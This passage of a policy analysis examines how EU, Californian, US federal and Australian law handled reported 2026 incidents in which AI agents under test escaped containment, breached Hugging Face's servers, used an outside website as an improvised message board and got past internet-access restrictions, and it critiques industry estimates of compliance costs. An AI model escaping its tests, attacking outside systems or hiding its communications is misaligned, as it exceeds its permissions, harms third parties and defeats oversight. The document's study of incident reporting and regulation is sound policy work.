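| The exemption ends when a model escapes | Any escape that affects the EU market | An escape that harms only people elsewhere |
| The developer failed to assess the risks of development | Poor precautions, even if nobody in Europe was harmed | A model the developer never intends to offer in the EU |

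The third argument is the broadest and probably the hardest to defend, because if Article 55 covered everything a developer did before release, the research exemption would mean very little for frontier models. The second argument is easier to reconcile with the text, because a model attacking a real company's servers is no longer in a contained test. But that argument makes the duty depend on where the victim is, which the developer can't know in advance and may not discover for months.

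OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach anyway, so the Commission did not need to settle the question in July. A fine would require an answer, because OpenAI could challenge it in the EU's courts. The company could also argue that the fine punished conduct from before 2 August, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet issue fines. MLex reports that lawmakers and lawyers are already asking whether the Act should be updated to cover testing.

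### California, Washington and Australia

California had the only state frontier law in force. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. The summer's intrusions caused no known injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage. The state may therefore have had no right to a report on the Hugging Face breach, even though the developer is based in San Francisco.

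Another part of SB 53's definition might apply. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive it, so a lawyer could argue that the exception for tests does not apply. Lawyers could also dispute whether the agents' conduct amounted to deception and whether it showed such a risk. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from the state's public records law, so a filing would not necessarily become public.

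California's Attorney General could still investigate whether OpenAI and Anthropic had followed their published safety frameworks. According to ECO, Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating, but she did not name them or the laws they were using. The New York and Illinois acts were not yet in force, so those states would have had to rely on older laws, such as consumer protection statutes.

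At the federal level, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents. However, its main legal test is whether they treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, and a company could lose control of a model without misleading any customer.

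Australia has no frontier AI statute, so its authorities rely on more general laws. When intruders reach personal data and serious harm is likely, its privacy law requires the organisation holding the data, as the victim, to notify the regulator and the people affected. Suppose an AI agent being tested in San Francisco copies patient records from a clinic in Sydney, and nobody is injured. The clinic would probably have to report the breach, but it might not know where the intruder came from. California's law would not require the developer to report it, and under the Commission's reading EU law would not either, because the EU market was unaffected.

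The Hugging Face case suggests this problem is realistic. Hugging Face is a sophisticated technology company that later reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Even so, it did not know whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward.

### Incidents that went unreported

OpenAI did not file a report with the AI Office about two other cases, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. In the other, they used the RubyGems registry in May. Independent security researchers revealed this case four months later and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public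 information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" but doesn't say clearly how serious they must be, and Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. That reading is defensible for a message board that harmed nobody, but it makes reporting less useful for learning about risk, because agents that take over an outside website without permission have already shown the kind of behaviour that led to the Hugging Face attack. The RubyGems case came two months before that attack, so a report in May might have alerted the Commission to the problem, but only if OpenAI knew at the time what its agents were doing.

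The routes to disclosure differed in speed and detail. The Commission received notice of the Hugging Face breach quickly, but the public can't see what the notice contained, and Virkkunen's complaint suggests that incident reports covered single cases without showing a pattern. The voluntary accounts were fuller. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, five weeks after the first announcement and on the same day as a review by the independent evaluator METR. In the RubyGems case, outside researchers and journalists were the slowest to disclose, but they revealed what the company had not reported.

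Most of this record comes from two companies. Both had signed the whole Code of Practice, and one had searched its own logs. A developer that never searches has nothing to report, so the number of known incidents is not a reliable measure of which company is most careful. The episode also can't show how a developer outside the Code would behave, or whether regulators could cope with an attack that was killing people. It provides little evidence about whether a single authority would have done better, because any authority would have depended on developers noticing what their agents had done.

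### Overlapping inquiries

By November, the Commission, the FTC and several states were investigating frontier developers. Their investigations probably overlapped, since each would want to know what safeguards the developers had and whether they had worked. But the legal questions differed. The Commission had to decide whether a developer had assessed and reduced systemic risk, and the FTC had to decide whether it had misled or mistreated consumers. A state attorney general might have to decide whether the developer had kept its published promises.

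A developer could prepare one factual account and adapt it for each authority, as it could with incident reports, but an admission to one authority might become evidence for another. A company that told the Commission its risk assessment had been inadequate could give California proof that it had broken its own framework. Overlapping inquiries can therefore make companies less candid, even when their demands don't conflict.

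The authorities seem to have shared little with each other. Virkkunen knew that American states were investigating, but her office learned of some incidents from the press, which suggests that no other government had told it about them. The EU shared more with its own advisory bodies. Virkkunen discussed incidents with the Act's panel of independent scientists in October. The panel heard about cases at Google DeepMind, Meta and outside evaluators as well as at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Punto Informatico. In November the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on incidents, according to Uuk.

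Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality arrangement. SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and to other state agencies, but it doesn't mention foreign regulators. An agreement between the Commission and California could be among the easiest improvements to the patchwork, since neither side would have to change its rules for developers. It would help less with incidents that one side's law didn't require anyone to report.

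### Why the developers paused

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Along with the pause, it tightened security and monitoring, according to the OECD's automatically generated summary, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

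No public order from a regulator required any of this. OpenAI announced its pause six days before the Commission sent its first requests, so those requests can't have caused the pause. The Commission had been able to demand corrective measures since 2 August, but in December it said it had only asked for information. The US government had no statutory power to suspend a model for catastrophic risk, though the FRONTIER Act would create one.

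Law may have had an indirect influence. Both companies knew that the Commission could now investigate them, and a voluntary pause would help them argue that they had taken the problem seriously. SB 53 also makes a developer's published framework enforceable, which gave both companies a legal reason to keep their own safety promises.

The companies' own safety judgements better explain the pauses. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's highest level of cyber risk, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. Once a model reaches that level, OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, which gave the company a reason to restrict work on Astra. In September OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past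 restrictions on its internet access, and only days after that failure it paused other work with its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

Public pressure probably mattered too. By August the Hugging Face attack had been in the news for a month, and a company that had made no visible response would have faced harder questions from customers, employees and governments. It is impossible to tell from the dates how much OpenAI was responding to this pressure and how much to its own concern about its models, because both came from the same incident.

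Since the pauses were voluntary, the developers also decided when to end them. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, four days after the Commission's first requests, and needed no regulator's permission.

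## What fragmentation costs, in money and in safety work

By November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were answering questions from the European Commission while the FTC and several US states ran their own inquiries. Responding takes money and staff time, but fragmentation causes only part of that cost. A developer pays something to comply with any rule, and pays extra when a second authority wants a different form, deadline or test. Replacing several regimes with a single, equally strict one would save only the extra cost. Most published estimates don't separate it from the basic cost of complying.

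### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest figure in the American debate over AI preemption is CCIA's estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035. CCIA lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, gets the total by adding $39 billion in savings from cheaper government contracts to $561 billion in extra tax revenue.

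For the contracts, Wagener expects the government to spend $1.3 trillion over ten years on professional services such as consulting and accounting. CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive. He assumes, without giving evidence, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%, and takes 20% of 15% to get a 3% saving.

The tax figure has a more serious problem, which is that it credits preemption with all of AI's forecast contribution to the economy. Wagener takes a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise American GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and counts 17.3% of the added output as federal revenue. The calculation works only if AI would add nothing to GDP for a decade while state laws remained in force. His contract estimate assumes a much smaller effect, with uniform rules raising adoption by a fifth. Applying the same fifth to the tax revenue would reduce it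 from $561 billion to about $112 billion, and the total to about $151 billion, though the assumption of a fifth is itself unsupported.

Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), Wagener estimated the savings at up to $269 billion. The estimate more than doubled mainly because he changed how he counted AI's effect on growth. In May he assumed a constant gain of $120 billion in output each year, or $1.2 trillion over the decade. In November he assumed the yearly gain would grow to $659 billion by 2035, for a total of about $3.2 trillion. Neither calculation uses the number of state AI laws or the cost of complying with them.

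### Figures borrowed from other laws

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours federal preemption of state privacy laws, often supplies figures for this debate. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* opens with the 590,000 hours that Meta's engineers spent complying with the EU's Digital Markets Act. ITIF describes this work as "completing paperwork for a foreign regulator".

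The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for very large online platforms and does not address frontier safety. The number comes from a compliance report in which Meta (2024) attributes the hours to "engineering and technical work" on changes to its products, so it measures redesign rather than paperwork. If an hour cost Meta $200, the work for this one law would have cost $118 million. Some of this may still be a cost of fragmentation, because Meta made the changes for the EU and a few neighbouring countries. Had more governments adopted the same law, Meta could have spread the engineering cost over more users.

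ITIF's work on privacy comes closer to measuring the cost of fragmentation because it separates what a state's law costs businesses inside the state from what it costs those outside. According to MediaPost's *Privacy Pastiche*, ITIF estimates that California's privacy law costs businesses $46 billion a year inside the state and $32 billion outside. ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws* projects that 50 such laws would cost out-of-state businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years. Only a few states had passed such a law when ITIF published the projection in January 2022.

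Out-of-state costs overstate the cost of differing rules. A Texas company selling to Californians pays to comply with California's law, but it would also pay to comply with a federal privacy law, so only the excess is due to the patchwork. That excess depends partly on how much of its compliance work the company can reuse. Ash Johnson's June 2026 report for ITIF found that the broad state privacy laws have more similarities than differences, which should make reuse easier. The three frontier acts are even more alike.

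Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) warn that state AI rules could mean up to 713,000 fewer jobs and $53.7 billion less GDP by 2030, but their estimate doesn't measure the effect of fragmentation. They took a Colorado think tank's projection that the state's 2024 AI Act would lower productivity by 1% and applied it to the whole country. Every state has the same rule in that scenario, so none of the estimated loss comes from differences between states, and a federal law copied from Colorado's would produce the same estimate. Colorado has since replaced the act, before it took effect.

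It is also odd that the national job loss is about 18 times the think tank's figure for Colorado, while the national loss of output is less than 8 times the Colorado figure.

Crenshaw and Richards argue that a company operating nationwide must in effect follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. CCIA warns instead of "50 bespoke compliance programs". A company can follow the strictest version of some rules nationwide and comply with others state by state, but for any single rule it chooses whichever approach is cheaper. An estimate that added the two costs together would therefore count the same burden twice.

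Official and academic estimates are more careful, but they cover high-risk uses of AI under one law rather than frontier duties. The App Association (2025), a trade group for app developers, cites an EU-funded study that put compliance at 17.22% of the cost of building a regulated AI system. That is the top of the 6% to 17% range that Siegmann and Anderljung reported. Helzer, also writing for the Chamber, cites the EU's own impact assessment, which puts small companies' initial costs at €300,000 to €400,000 and their annual costs at about €29,000 per system. There seems to be no official or academic estimate of what the frontier duties cost, or of how much the differences between them add.

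### The survey of 1,000 companies

Articles critical of European AI rules often cite a survey of more than 1,000 technology companies, in which many developers reported delayed launches and removed features. FII Institute's *Politics Is Local, But AI Is Everywhere* (2026) uses the survey without naming its sponsor, the App Association, which gets more than half its funding from Apple. The association confirmed that share in 2022 but said it was not beholden to Apple, according to MacTech's *App Association gets most of its funding from Apple* (2022). The association's summary of the survey results includes a member's complaint that Apple's AI features arrive late in the EU.

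The original consists of two online surveys that the polling company TechnoMetrica ran through its panel partners. TechnoMetrica published them separately in 2025 as *EU & U.K. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings* and *U.S. 2025 Small Tech Business AI Survey Findings*.

| | EU and UK | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 557 | 516 |
| Dates in 2025 | 26 August to 7 September | 21 to 27 August |
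| Who answered | Owners and senior managers of technology companies with up to 250 employees and revenue under $35 million | The same |
| Developers who said regulation had delayed a product | 58% | 44% |
| Share who named fragmented rules as a cause of delay | 4% | 8% of the delayed developers |

Only about half the European companies developed AI, so the finding on removed features comes from roughly 280 companies. Of these, 35% had removed or downgraded a feature to comply with EU rules and 60% had not, as Jones (2025) also reports in *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*. The changes most often involved data handling and safety checks. A third of the companies that made changes had added or expanded a disclaimer, so some of these "downgrades" may have left users better protected.

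TechnoMetrica's reports summarise the answers without reproducing the questionnaire, so the questions' exact wording is unknown. Developers could answer that regulations had delayed product development "significantly" or "somewhat". As summarised, the question covers all regulation, so respondents could have had privacy or competition law in mind. The British companies, 22% of the European sample, were based in a country without an AI Act. When the survey closed, the EU's high-risk rules had not taken effect, and its duties for general-purpose models had applied for about five weeks.

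The survey provides little evidence about fragmentation. In the United States, about ten of the 126 delayed developers (8%) blamed differing rules. Others may have meant much the same when they blamed regulatory uncertainty (18%) or gave one of the many answers that TechnoMetrica classed as "other". Even so, differing rules were far from the leading complaint.

The App Association's summary also gives an alarming estimate of the cost of delay, $109,000 to $375,000 a year for the average European company. Most of this is money that companies supposedly failed to save because AI tools reached them late. The App Association describes the method in a footnote. It starts with a typical company's yearly operating expenses of $1.75 million and multiplies them by four fractions:

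- the share of companies that save money with AI (85%)
- the share that face delays (60%)
- the part of the savings that depends on the delayed models (50%)
- the part that workarounds don't recover (70%)

The result is about 18% of expenses, or $312,000 for a delay of a year.

The calculation leaves out how much AI saves. European companies that saved money reported a median cost reduction of 8.9%. Including that figure cuts the loss from a one-year delay to about $28,000. Adding the association's separate estimate of lost revenue, which assumes that affected companies lose 5% to 10% of their revenue, brings the total to roughly $38,000 to $90,000.

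The App Association's *EU-style Tech Regulations Set Back UK and European Startups and SMEs*, the press release for the survey, also overstates a result. It reports that 76% of respondents thought regulation affected adoption "at least moderately". In TechnoMetrica's results the figure is 52%, and reaches 76% only if it includes those who saw a slight effect.

Of the European companies, 61% expected regulation to speed up adoption by creating clarity and trust, while 16% expected it to slow adoption. Neither the summary nor the press release includes these figures. The largest group, 43%, expected compliance to cost $5,000 to $25,000 a year, which is between 0.2% and 1.2% of the sample's median revenue. These opinions are no better evidence of what will happen than the complaints are, but they come from the same respondents.

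In a separate figure that does concern conflicting state laws, Crenshaw and Richards report that 65% of small businesses worry these laws will raise their legal and compliance costs. The figure measures worry rather than spending, and neither survey covers the companies that train frontier models.

### Five regimes at $4 million each

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer faces five regimes and that complying with any one of them alone would cost $4 million a year. If 60% of the work, such as testing models and writing up the results, serves all five, the developer pays for it once, at $2.4 million. The other 40%, such as local filings and legal advice, must be repeated for each regime at $1.6 million, or $8 million in all. The total is $10.4 million a year.

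| | Yearly cost | Share of $100 million revenue | Share of $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regime | $4 million | 4% | 0.02% |
| Five regimes, no shared work | $20 million | 20% | 0.1% |
| Five regimes, 60% shared | $10.4 million | 10.4% | 0.052% |
| Extra cost of five regimes over one, 60% shared | $6.4 million | 6.4% | 0.032% |

If complying with each of n regimes costs C on its own, and a share s of the work serves all of them, fragmentation adds C(n − 1)(1 − s). Raising the shared part from 60% to 90% would cut the extra cost from $6.4 million to $1.6 million without removing any regime. A common reporting form could therefore save most of the money that a single regulator would save.

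Relative to revenue, the burden on the smaller company is 200 times as heavy, which is why exemption thresholds matter. Suppose three of the five regimes are US states that exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, and the other two don't. The smaller company then pays $5.6 million for two regimes instead of $10.4 million for five, so its burden falls from 10.4% of revenue to 5.6%. The large company's costs stay the same. But the state acts would still require a small frontier developer to publish model reports and report incidents, so its saving would be somewhat smaller.

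Thresholds also make costs jump. When this company's revenue passed $500 million, it would owe an extra $4.8 million a year, or about 1% of revenue. That seems too little to make a fast-growing developer limit its sales.

For the larger company, a federal law that replaced the three state laws with one equally demanding regime would save $3.2 million, or 0.016% of revenue. A launch delay caused by complying with one of the regimes could easily cost more. The company earns about $385 million a week, so losing even 5% of a week's revenue would cost it $19 million. Large developers therefore have more reason to fear rules that delay a launch than additional filings.

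### Time taken from safety work

Staff time may be a better measure than money of the effect on safety work, because few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities and a developer can't quickly hire more of them. The extra $6.4 million would pay for 16 people at $400,000 each. Safety work might not suffer if they were all lawyers, but if they all came from a safety team of 100, the team would lose 16% of its time.

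Fritz and Giardini, who oversee the Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, argue that differing rules divert effort. They compared 11 AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and found that even governments pursuing the same principle impose different requirements. In their view, a company dealing with an incident will spend considerable resources on notifying various authorities instead of limiting the harm. This is plausible, but they studied the rules, not how companies respond to incidents. ITIF similarly complains that Meta's engineers were not "hardening AI safety systems", but gives no reason to think Meta would otherwise have assigned them to safety.

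How much fragmentation takes away from safety work depends largely on who does the additional compliance work. A lawyer can adapt a finished report for a fourth authority, but when a regulator asks why a model behaved strangely in a test, someone who ran the test has to answer. Frontier developers don't seem to have published any figures on how their safety staff divide their time, so nobody outside the companies can say how much of it goes to regulators.

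Repeated evaluations could also waste specialists' time. There is little sign so far that developers rerun whole evaluations for each authority, since the main risk assessments in OpenAI's, Google's and xAI's frameworks apply everywhere. Government institutes do repeat some of the testing, but this can be useful if they use different methods. Suppose a test misses a dangerous ability 30% of the time. If a second institute uses an independent method that is equally fallible, both will miss the ability only 9% of the time. If it repeats the first test, the chance that both miss it may stay close to 30%. The waste comes from identical repetition, and there are no public data on how common that is.

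### What developers are willing to disclose

Some of the cautious wording in developers' safety frameworks may come from fear that one authority will use an admission made to another. But a single regulator with the power to fine would also encourage caution. It would be evidence that fragmentation was the cause if a developer told one authority something and withheld it from the public or another authority because of legal risk elsewhere, but no such case is publicly known.

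In a post for Völkerrechtsblog, Sharma argues that companies facing overlapping liability may rationally delay deploying a product because they can't predict the legal consequences if it fails. He compares this with excessive caution in the early years of EU privacy law but gives no data. Delays could help or hurt frontier safety, since a developer might use the time for more testing.

Sharma also warns that storing data separately in each country can give attackers more targets and make security harder to supervise. The same would apply to model weights if governments insisted on local copies. None of the frontier laws requires that, so for now the risk is hypothetical.

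Incompatible incident data are easier to document. Because the legal definitions differ, the Hugging Face breach could appear in the EU's records but not in California's. Someone comparing official totals might wrongly conclude that Europe has more incidents. Adding the totals can also count incidents twice. If a developer reports six incidents to the EU and five to New York, and three are the same, the totals add up to 11 for only eight incidents. A shared reference number for each incident would prevent the double counting, but the records would still omit incidents that no law required the developer to report.

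The legal mismatch is clear, but we don't know how it affects safety. Virkkunen complained that individual reports gave her no overall picture, but those reports came from within a single regime, so merging the regimes would not necessarily have helped.

### Evaluators shut out

The best-documented harm is that foreign evaluators lost access under the June 2026 export-control directive. This loss is weaker evidence against separate safety laws, because the United States issued the directive under national security powers that it would still have if every country adopted the same safety rules. Nobody has shown that an evaluator missed a danger because of the lost access. Evaluators can also be left without access when developers can choose whether to grant it, as may have happened to the Commission with Mythos.

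### What states can learn from one another

Separate rules let governments try different solutions and let researchers compare the results, as Kesari did with data-breach laws. Even Johnson's report, which calls the privacy patchwork unworkable in the long term, advises Congress to learn from the policies that states have tried.

The effects of state frontier laws will be harder to measure than those of breach-notification laws. A breach notice goes to customers in a particular state, so researchers can compare people in that state with people elsewhere. No audit has taken place yet, but an Illinois audit will examine a developer that offers the same models in Ohio. If the audit improves the developer's safety work, people in both states benefit, so Ohio can't serve as a comparison. Researchers will have to rely on what the auditors find and on changes over time, which may also have other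 causes.

### A second regulator when one fails

Having several authorities also protects against the failure of one, as the 737 MAX groundings and California's car standards showed. The evidence is thinner for frontier AI. The Commission could question OpenAI about the Hugging Face breach when California may have had no right to a report, but it is not known whether the Commission's questions made any model safer.

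The protection is greatest when authorities get their information independently. If they all rely on the same report from the developer, an omission misleads all of them. Each authority may also leave a difficult investigation to the others, especially if it expects them to have more staff or stronger powers. A confidentiality agreement that lets regulators compare what a company has told each of them would reduce both problems, though it might make the company more guarded.

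### Strict rules that spread

A strict rule in one place can improve practice elsewhere. In the clearest example among frontier developers, American companies added harmful manipulation to the risks their frameworks cover, though this doesn't show that the models Americans use now have better safeguards against it.

Supporters and opponents of state regulation partly agree on how a strict rule spreads. Crenshaw and Richards say that the most restrictive state binds every national business, which they count as a cost and a supporter of the rule would count as a benefit. Who is right depends on the rule. Better protection of model weights would help people in every state, while a report that no one reads would waste the same specialists' time everywhere.

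### How to measure the net effect

A useful study would compare the patchwork with a single regime of equal strictness. Comparing it with no regulation would mix the effects of fragmentation with the effects of having rules at all, as the Chamber's figures do.

Developers could start by confidentially recording how many hours their safety and legal staff spend on each duty and for which authority. The records should begin before New York's and Illinois's acts take effect on 1 January 2027, so that researchers can see what the new laws change. Researchers could make further comparisons when Illinois's audits start in 2028, or if a federal law displaced some state duties and left others. With so few large developers, though, one company's new model or bad year could easily hide the effect of a law.

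An experiment using incident drills would directly test Fritz and Giardini's claim. Eight developers could each handle five simulated incidents. Researchers would randomly require the response team to notify either one authority or five, with the same information required overall. They would measure how long the team took to contain the incident and how accurate its reports were. If notifying five authorities slowed containment, a second round could test whether a common form removed the delay.

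To assess the quality of evaluations, independent testers could examine models without knowing which rules had applied to them, and record any dangerous abilities that the developer's report had missed. This would measure the quality of safety work better than counting tests or pages.

Drills and blind tests would still not measure the value of a second regulator, which matters only when another has failed. Researchers would therefore also need a record of each time one authority acted on a danger that another had overlooked, and each time all of them overlooked one.
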